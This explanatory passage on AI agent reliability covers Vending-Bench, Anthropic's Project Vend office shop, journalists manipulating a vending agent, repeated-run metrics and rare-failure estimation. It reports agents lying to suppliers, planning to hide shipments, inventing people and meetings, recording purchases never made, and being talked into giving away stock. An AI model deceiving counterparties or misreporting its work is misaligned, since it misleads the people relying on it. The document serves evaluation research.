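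In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also misread the rules and concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The rule actually referred to ten days without paying the fee. The agent looked for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it treated the charge as theft from a closed company and wrote an email reporting it to the FBI. The software prompted it to continue its mission, but it replied that there was no business left to operate, although it still had $476. As with the bookings that followed from the misread date, each step was fairly reasonable if the previous one was right.

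Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money without sending anything. It then emailed the supplier every day. It shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

In o3-mini's worst run, the agent made the same mistake about a delivery and later began describing its actions instead of calling the tools. It kept announcing that it was moving on to the next day, but for about 1,300 messages it did nothing. This looks like self-conditioning, since every failed message gave the model another example to copy, but nobody altered the history to test that explanation.

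Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. It declared that its business had failed, and more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email it had already seen. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

Several models made the same first mistake, so it was closer to a steady bias than to random error, but their later behavior varied widely. A single-turn test could have caught that mistake by showing a model the delivery email and the failed restocking and asking what to do next. It would not have shown that one run would end with a letter to the FBI and another with 1,300 empty messages.

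Many of the failures also came early. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without making a sale, which is consistent with a falling hazard rate. But runs that survived the start also deteriorated. All the models used their tools less over time, with a marked drop after about 120 days.

### Was the memory full?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the models failed because they could not handle so much text. They compared the day each model stopped making sales with the day its 30,000-token memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but it kept making sales until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full.

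Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. That is weak evidence, because with nine data points the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The timing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's breakdown is stronger evidence. It came weeks after the memory was full, when the input had stopped getting longer, so growing length can't explain it. The models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than they received.

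More memory did not help either. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. These results don't rule out harm from what the memory contained, because a window of 30,000 tokens can hold many messages stating that the business has closed.

### Longer simulations and better models

A newer version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It includes problems the company had encountered with its real machines. Suppliers may overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the money in the bank at the end of the year, so it can't be compared with the earlier scores.

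In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of about $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 by September, while GPT-6 Sol made $14,428. Newer models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 that Claude Opus 5 made.

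The best models now tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline seen in 2025. But they still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, which is about four times the top score. Their main limit seems to be the quality of their business decisions rather than loss of coherence.

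A model can stay coherent and still behave badly. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged these lower prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments, and a single bad decision recorded there can affect every later delivery. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

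The final balance doesn't show how much of the money came from lying. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents run machines at several sites, makes the broader point that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### A real shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop and played the wholesaler. Unlike the simulated customers, Anthropic's employees could talk to the agent, over the messaging service Slack.

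Anthropic's *Project Vend* concludes that the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a large number and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

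Customers talked the agent into issuing many discount codes, and it let other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent agreed that this was a good point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it resumed offering them within days. A test of only its answer to the employee would not have detected that it later went back to discounting.

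On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, but its email tool could not send real ones.

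The agent eventually used the date, 1 April, as an explanation. Its notes recorded a meeting in which security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fools' joke. No such meeting took place, but inventing it helped the agent return to normal. An earlier invented event had helped to start the episode. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered.

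### Better tools, procedures and a manager

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also changed much of the agent's setup, adding a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and a tool for setting reminders. The inventory now always showed what each item had cost. The agent could also create payment links and collect the money before placing an order.

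New instructions also required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this phase, ranks this procedure among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

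Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic created a second agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The manager used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check on errors both were likely to make. A third agent that only designed and ordered merchandise was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work.

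The agents remained easy to mislead. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both the shopkeeper and the manager were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the manager agent, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organization had voted for a colleague's suggestion. The shopkeeper believed this, confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that the colleague had been elected to run the business.

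### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs took the experiment to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tested both the old and the new setups. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the *Journal*'s account, reports that the first version, using Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules strictly while only a handful of staff had access, and that the *Journal* then opened the channel to almost 70 journalists.

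One reporter spent hours trying to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After more than 140 messages, it accepted the story and announced that everything would be free for a day. But then another journalist told the agent that it was breaking a company rule he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. It set every price to zero, as FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) also recounts. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000.

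If a test had asked the agent only once to give away its stock, the agent might have sensibly refused. The reporter needed 140 messages, and the second journalist made his demand after the agent had already agreed to a giveaway.

### What the simulation had shown

In the first simulation, agents misunderstood the state of their own business and then acted on the misunderstanding. Agents outside the simulation did this too, as with the invented payment account and the imaginary colleague. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another case from 2026, in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists gave an Andon Labs agent dozens of requests at once before a conference. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

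The escalating language had also appeared in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real machines run by six models, found that the agents' messages seemed to become more extreme as the agents read their own and each other's words. In the worst cases, agents stopped using their tools efficiently. During a refund delay, one manager agent filled its notes with an imagined "nuclear payment" crisis.

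The first simulation could not have revealed that agents would give in to customers, because its customers only bought or did not buy. The discounts on request, the false claims of authority and the Soviet vending machine episode all required people who bargained and persisted. On Slack, people also copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, a kind of risk that nobody had simulated. No order went through, because a person still had to approve purchases.

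The newer simulation includes dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In it, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, whereas the office agents gave too much away. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent's bias in a simulation will have the same direction in a real shop. The simulation itself may not have made the agents harsher, since these models were newer and were told that only the final bank balance counts.

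### Tools or a better model?

Anthropic changed the model and the tools at around the same time, so its results don't show exactly how much each contributed. But some repairs clearly depended on tools and procedures. Displaying purchase costs makes it harder to sell at a loss by accident, and payment links reduce the risk that a customer never pays.

There is also evidence that a newer model was not enough. One of Andon Labs' agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic also used in its second phase. The agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 from that credit. In August 2025, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Reminding an agent of its goal and asking whether its plans were feasible often got it back on track.

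Some of the improvement may have come from customers putting less pressure on the agent, since Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. The newsroom trial suggests that this pressure could matter a lot, because the agent there broke down only after more people started talking to it.

Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that the machine at Anthropic had become "a bit boring" after six months, and that he doubted humans could do much better. His judgment is informal, and his company runs the machine. Anthropic was also reporting on its own model, although it published many embarrassing failures.

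### One business and a handful of runs

The simulation is easier to repeat than the shop, but five or six runs are too few to measure how often an agent derails. An agent that derails in one run out of five, on average, has a 33% chance of getting through five runs without derailing. To be 95% confident that an agent derails less than 10% of the time, one would need 29 runs with no derailment, which would cost about $23,500 at GPT-6 Astra's $810 per simulated year. Each office trial happened only once, and Anthropic kept changing the setup during the trial.

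Success with vending machines may also be weak evidence of how agents would do in other businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an Andon Labs agent manages two human employees. Petersson told Lichtenberg that agents do better in simpler operations, and that shops and cafés are messier. A Stockholm café lost $6,000 while a Gemini model ran it, before Andon Labs replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

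Agents that choose their own business have not done well so far either. All 15 businesses shown in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* were losing money, and ten had made no sales, though new businesses often lose money at first.

Andon Labs now also copies the state of a real deployment into a simulation and continues from there, which ZenML calls a "digital clone". Researchers can then run the same moment many times, which they can't do in a real shop, and the agent starts from a history that real customers helped create. The agent may also be less likely to recognize that it is being tested.

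## Repeated and altered runs as tests of reliability

Developers can rarely repeat a month-long run in a real shop, but they can repeat a short task as many times as their budget allows. Even so, most benchmarks report only *pass@1*, an agent's chance of succeeding on a single attempt, averaged over all tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, also averaged over all tasks.

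Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 90%, but the first has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the second has a pass^8 of 90%. Once a company knows which tasks the second agent fails, it could keep the agent away from them, but it couldn't do the same with the first agent, which might fail at any task.

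For a given pass@1 of *p*, pass^k lies between *p*ᵏ, when every task has the same chance of success, and *p*, when the agent fails the same tasks every time. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites GPT-4o's pass@1 of 61% and pass^8 of 25% on the retail tasks of τ-bench. If every task had had the same chance of success, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. So GPT-4o solved many of the tasks almost every time, and its failures were concentrated in the others.

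Researchers estimate pass^k for a task by running it *n* times and calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If six of eight runs succeed and *k* is 2, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 54%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^k on average.

The gap remains large for recent models. *E-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-step tasks in real software products and counts an attempt as a success only if the agent makes exactly the right changes. The best model tested, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 74% of attempts. It solved 88% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 59% all three times, so it had mixed results on 29% of the tasks.

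A single pass through a benchmark also gives an uncertain pass@1. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models with two kinds of agent software. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task they picked, and it varied even at temperature zero. A new version of an agent may therefore score two points higher without being any better.

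### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) tests more than repeated runs of the same task. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and splits them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

*Consistency* is how similar repeated runs are. For each task, *outcome consistency* is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Two other measures compare the mix and order of the agent's actions. If the agent searches, opens a page, searches again and answers in one run, but searches twice, opens the page and answers in another, the runs would score 1 for mix but only 0.5 for order. A fourth measure falls as the cost and time of the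 runs become more variable.

*Robustness* is how well the agent copes with altered conditions. The researchers made tools fail, changed data formats (for example, writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM), and had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with realistic typos and abbreviations. They divided accuracy under these conditions by ordinary accuracy and capped the result at 1, so a drop from 80% to 72% gives a score of 0.9.

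*Predictability* is how well the agent can judge its own success. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. *Calibration* measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent that assigns 70% confidence to every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the failures. The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination. It is one minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

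*Safety* here covers only how often agents break rules and how much harm this does. GPT-4o read the runs and looked for violations such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. To calculate the score, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and the most serious has a severity of 1. One violation of the most serious kind in 100 tasks therefore gives the same score, 0.99, as minor violations in four of them. Partly because an average can hide rare but serious violations in this way, the researchers report safety separately from their overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

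### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted GAIA's 165 research questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Including the faulty tasks made agents look less predictable, because an agent that is confident in a correct solution seems overconfident if the benchmark marks it wrong.

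Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Recent models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. They did not consistently get better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on GAIA. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but often in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

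Accuracy and the reliability score use different scales, so comparing their growth can mislead. The most accurate agent on the tracker fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one (20% against 83%), and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score is about half that of the least accurate agent (0.15 against 0.31). Reliability has therefore improved more slowly than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than the two ranges suggest. Robustness also makes up a third of the reliability score, and even weak models were already close to the maximum on it.

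The measures also partly depend on accuracy. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and the least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others. The Brier score can rise without the agent getting better at predicting when it will succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% scores 0.84. The tracker's most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.81, slightly less than if it had reported 80% every time.

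In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list reasons they could be wrong. They acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years, but the researchers expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. Unpredictable failures would also matter less if they were very rare. The researchers think agents working alone where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for this, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

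### Tests that change the length of the task

None of these twelve measures shows how reliability changes with task length. Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by how long they would take a person. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task, with two kinds of agent software, and collected 23,392 runs. The table shows the results for the simpler software. The last three rows show scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completed subtasks.

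| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Success fell by 24 points overall, but almost all of the drop came before the two-hour mark, and success barely declined on document tasks. One reason is that human working time does not reliably predict how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

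Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, but this depends on how much longer they assume the long tasks are. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of those lasting 30 to 120 minutes. If errors were independent and the longer tasks had four times as many steps, the expected success rate would be 0.758⁴, or 33%, which is higher than the model achieved. But measured by human working time, the longer tasks are at least six times as long, which lowers the expected rate to 19% or less, below the model's actual rate. As with METR's data, the long tasks may also be harder for reasons other than length.

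Performance on the short tasks predicted fairly well which models would do well on the longest ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But some models with similar scores on the shortest tasks differed widely on the longest. For example, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B solved 74.7% and 75.8% of the shortest tasks, but 54.5% and 34.3% of the longest.

The second kind of agent software let the models save notes, which it then showed them at every step. On tasks longer than half an hour, the notes did not clearly help any model, and six of the ten performed worse with them, perhaps because writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context.

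Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent starts to act incoherently, and found the most in two of the best models. Their detector measures how varied the tools are in any five consecutive calls, and at the threshold they chose, it flags any agent that uses at least four different tools. A capable agent might do that on purpose. The detector would never flag an agent that keeps repeating the same useless call, although Khanal and colleagues count such loops as meltdowns.

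### Lengthening the same task

The HORIZON benchmark comes closer to changing only the length of the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions than that.

They lengthen tasks in two ways. In operating-system and database tasks, they insert steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check or another filter. In web and simulated robot tasks, they combine several tasks into one. Each difficulty level keeps all the tasks from the level below and adds longer ones.

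The study covered more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came almost at once in the web and robot tasks, but later in the operating-system and database tasks. In every domain except the robot tasks, the gap between models also narrowed at the drop, because all of them were failing most of the time.

An agent that succeeds at 80% of single tasks would complete five in a row only 33% of the time, even if no task affected another. A lower success rate on long tasks is therefore not by itself evidence that errors compound, particularly when the long task combines separate ones. In this example, only a rate below 33% would suggest that the tasks interfere with each other.

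Wang, Bai and colleagues also sorted the failures into seven types: problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, poor planning, earlier errors that build up, information that no longer fits in memory, and *catastrophic forgetting*, their term for ignoring an instruction that is still in the agent's context. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments data, and the agent later proposes deleting part of it while cleaning up. Planning and memory problems accounted for a substantial share of failures.

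A language model did most of the sorting. Two experts who labeled the same 40 failed runs agreed moderately well (kappa 0.61), and the model agreed more closely with one expert (0.84, also on 40 runs). The model can therefore imitate one person's use of the categories, but the categories may not be clear-cut, since another expert applied them differently.

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues vary the scale of three environments in which agents must discover hidden rules. Runs average more than 60 tool calls at the standard scale and more than 400 at the largest. People score much higher than the agents.

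### Inserting an error on purpose

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but not how well it recovers, because the tester doesn't control when the agent makes a mistake. A tester can measure recovery by inserting a mistake deliberately. The 2026 review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists recoverability as something to measure in any system that keeps a memory or acts on the outside world.

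The Princeton study included a simple altered-run test, in which software made 20% of tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors and similar faults. Most agents did nearly as well as without the faults. But the test was milder than the 20% figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees the fault, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time, so a fault reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. On a task with 20 calls, the agent would see no faults in about two-thirds of runs.

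A timeout is also easy to notice, so a harder test inserts an error that looks normal. A tester could stop the trip agent after ten steps, save the state of the run, and change the conference date in a copy of the agent's notes from 5 June to 6 May. The tester would then continue the run many times from both the changed and the unchanged copy. If 80% of the unchanged runs end with a correct booking but only 60% of the changed ones do, the agent recovers from the error about three-quarters of the time.

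This supplies the repair rate that the simple model, *p*ⁿ, leaves out. Suppose 30% of ordinary runs contain a serious mistake, and the agent recovers from three-quarters of them. If nothing else goes wrong, it will succeed in 92.5% of runs, instead of the 70% it would manage without recovery.

The result depends on which error the tester inserts and when. The agent may easily correct a wrong date before it has paid for the flight, but not afterwards. It also needs some way to notice the error, such as a later visit to the conference website. In Serval's ledger experiment, the model never corrected a count that was 10 too high until the software showed it the right number. Agents may also recover less often from their own mistakes than from inserted ones, because their own mistakes occur mostly where the task is difficult for them.

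### How much a clean record proves

If an agent's true failure rate is *q*, the chance that it completes *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a failure-free result at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is close to 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would mean in 10,000 uses |
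|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs. The agent must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 2,000 uses meets the target but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

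The cost of 3,000 runs varies enormously. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per run for open-weight models, so 3,000 runs would cost $15. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. That is just under $2 each, so 3,000 would cost about $5,500. GPT-6 Astra's simulated year with a vending machine cost $810, and 3,000 of those runs would cost $2.4 million. Long tasks are the most likely to contain rare failures and the most expensive to repeat.

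The calculation also requires independent runs that resemble real use. Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 runs, but only 100 tasks. Suppose an agent always fails one kind of task that makes up 0.5% of real use. There is a 61% chance that the 100 tasks include none of that kind. All 3,000 runs could then succeed, suggesting a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is at least 0.5%.

Runs can share other causes of success. Princeton University reports that agents in its earlier tests could sometimes access GAIA's correct answers in a file on the test machine or in copies online. Extra runs under those conditions could only have made the inflated score look more certain. The researchers have since blocked this access.

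The agent or its work may also change after the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without telling anyone. Customers may start making new kinds of requests, as the journalists did with the vending machine. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents, because there is no fixed list of the web pages, tools and requests agents will encounter, and no agreement on what counts as a failure.

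### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has a 97% chance of not appearing in 3,000 test runs, but would happen about ten times in a million uses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behavior nobody saw during development can become prominent in this way. Estimating such a rate directly to within about 10% would take around 10 million runs, according to *SCARCE* (2026). Researchers have therefore adapted methods from physics and engineering that concentrate on the runs most likely to fail. Most of this work so far concerns single responses or short conversations.

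In *importance sampling*, testers choose risky cases more often than they occur in real use, then correct for this in the calculation. Suppose 1% of requests involve refunds in a foreign currency, and the agent gets 1% of those wrong, causing one failure in 10,000 uses. If testers spend 1,000 runs on these requests, they will see about ten failures. They can then multiply the 1% failure rate by the 1% share of requests to estimate how often these failures occur in real use, with far fewer runs than random sampling would need.

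*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the choice of cases. The method samples benchmark problems, finds where the failures are, samples more heavily there, and repeats. This works because the failures studied were concentrated in certain kinds of problem. The method still draws some cases from the original mix so that other kinds of problem are tested too.

The estimated failure rate can be too low if testers hardly sample one kind of failure. If another 1% of requests involve group bookings, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong, the true failure rate is six in 10,000 instead of one. A test of foreign refunds alone would miss the difference. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. If a few such cases do turn up in the sample, each one gets so much weight that the estimate becomes very unstable.

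*Subset simulation* divides a rare failure into a series of more common events. If one run in ten gets partway to a disaster, one in ten of those gets further, and so on through five stages, the disaster happens once in 100,000 runs. Testers can estimate each one-in-ten chance from a modest number of runs, but they need a score for how close a run is to failing. Such a score might be easy to write for an agent that overspends a budget, and very hard for one that might mislead a customer. *SCARCE* is an attempt to apply the method where no expert can write the score.

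In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its responses and generate more continuations of those that seem more likely to go wrong. They use the model's internal activity to choose which responses to copy, and correct for the extra copies by giving each one less weight. With an agent, testers would also have to copy the files, accounts and anything else it had changed. The method helps little when a failure has no early sign, such as when a single wrong click deletes a database.

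*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses the more modest problem of choosing which prompts to run more often when many have shown no failure after a few runs each. It ranks them using the first results and what the prompts have in common, without trying to estimate each one's failure rate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a limited set of test questions. It measures the chance that each question produces an unwanted response, then uses the highest values to predict the worst that a much larger number of questions would produce. This assumes that the most dangerous questions follow the same statistical pattern beyond the range of the test, and that later users will ask similar questions. The paper suggests building the test from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as data from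 real use comes in.

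## Benchmark scores and recorded work inside AI companies

Testers choose tasks in advance and define success. In real use, people ask for whatever they need, change their minds, and step in when something looks wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often coding agents succeeded at requests from its research staff, so benchmark results can be compared with everyday work.

### How OpenAI judged real requests

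OpenAI used an *agentic classifier*, an AI agent that examines records of work and sorts them into categories, to judge whether each request had succeeded. The company grouped the requests by how long a person would have needed to complete them. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups, but people often had to help with the longer tasks. Over the last six months covered, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

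Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an update, which it dates to 18 November, on work that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae, the company warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

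Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories of work from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

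The September figures leave out every request whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If 45 of 100 requests succeed, 35 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 56%, but the true rate could be from 45% to 65%. When a researcher says nothing about the result, the work may have been fine, or the researcher may have given up and done it by hand. Long tasks probably have unclear outcomes more often. If so, leaving those outcomes out also affects how much success appears to fall as tasks get longer.

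### A horizon of minutes

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that such records contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Using OpenAI's charts and a similar one in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report for that model, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

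Naam compared these with 80% horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. The resulting estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons from recorded work at those companies. These estimates are extrapolations, and an error of five points would double or halve the gap. The last point on the METR chart that Naam shows is a measured horizon of four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times as long as the 16-minute horizon at OpenAI, but it comes from a different company's model.

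The percentages OpenAI published allow a rough check. In METR's curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. The October odds fell from 0.85 for the shorter tasks to 0.54 for the longer ones, with assumed midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Extending the curve to still shorter tasks gives odds of 4, which is an 80% success rate, at about 16 minutes.

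| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

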